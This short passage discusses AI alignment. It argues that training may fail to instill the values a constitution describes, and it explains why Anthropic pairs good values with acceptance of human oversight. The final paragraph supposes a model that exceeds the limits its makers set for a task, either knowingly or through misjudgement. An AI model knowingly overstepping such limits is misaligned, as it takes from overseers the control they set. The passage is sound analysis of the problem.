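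The constitution removes Bensinger's difficulty of having to express "Friendly" in code, but training must still make the model act on what it has read. A model could learn every sentence of the constitution as a fact about Anthropic, and accurately predict what Anthropic would approve of, without having the values the constitution describes. Gradient descent has to instill those values, and nobody can yet confirm that it has by reading the model's parameters.

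Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, above its wider ethical judgement, because training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The company thus asks one model both to have good values and to accept correction in case it does not. Yudkowsky warned in "AGI Ruin" against switching between these two aims. Anthropic combines them because each may compensate for a failure of the other, but it teaches the model to accept correction through the same training that may have gone wrong.

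Even an obvious failure may not reveal which part of a model went wrong. Suppose a model exceeds the limits its makers set for a task. The failure could come from its aims, if it recognized the limits and continued anyway, like a genie that knows and doesn't care. It could also come from its knowledge, if it misjudged where the limits were.
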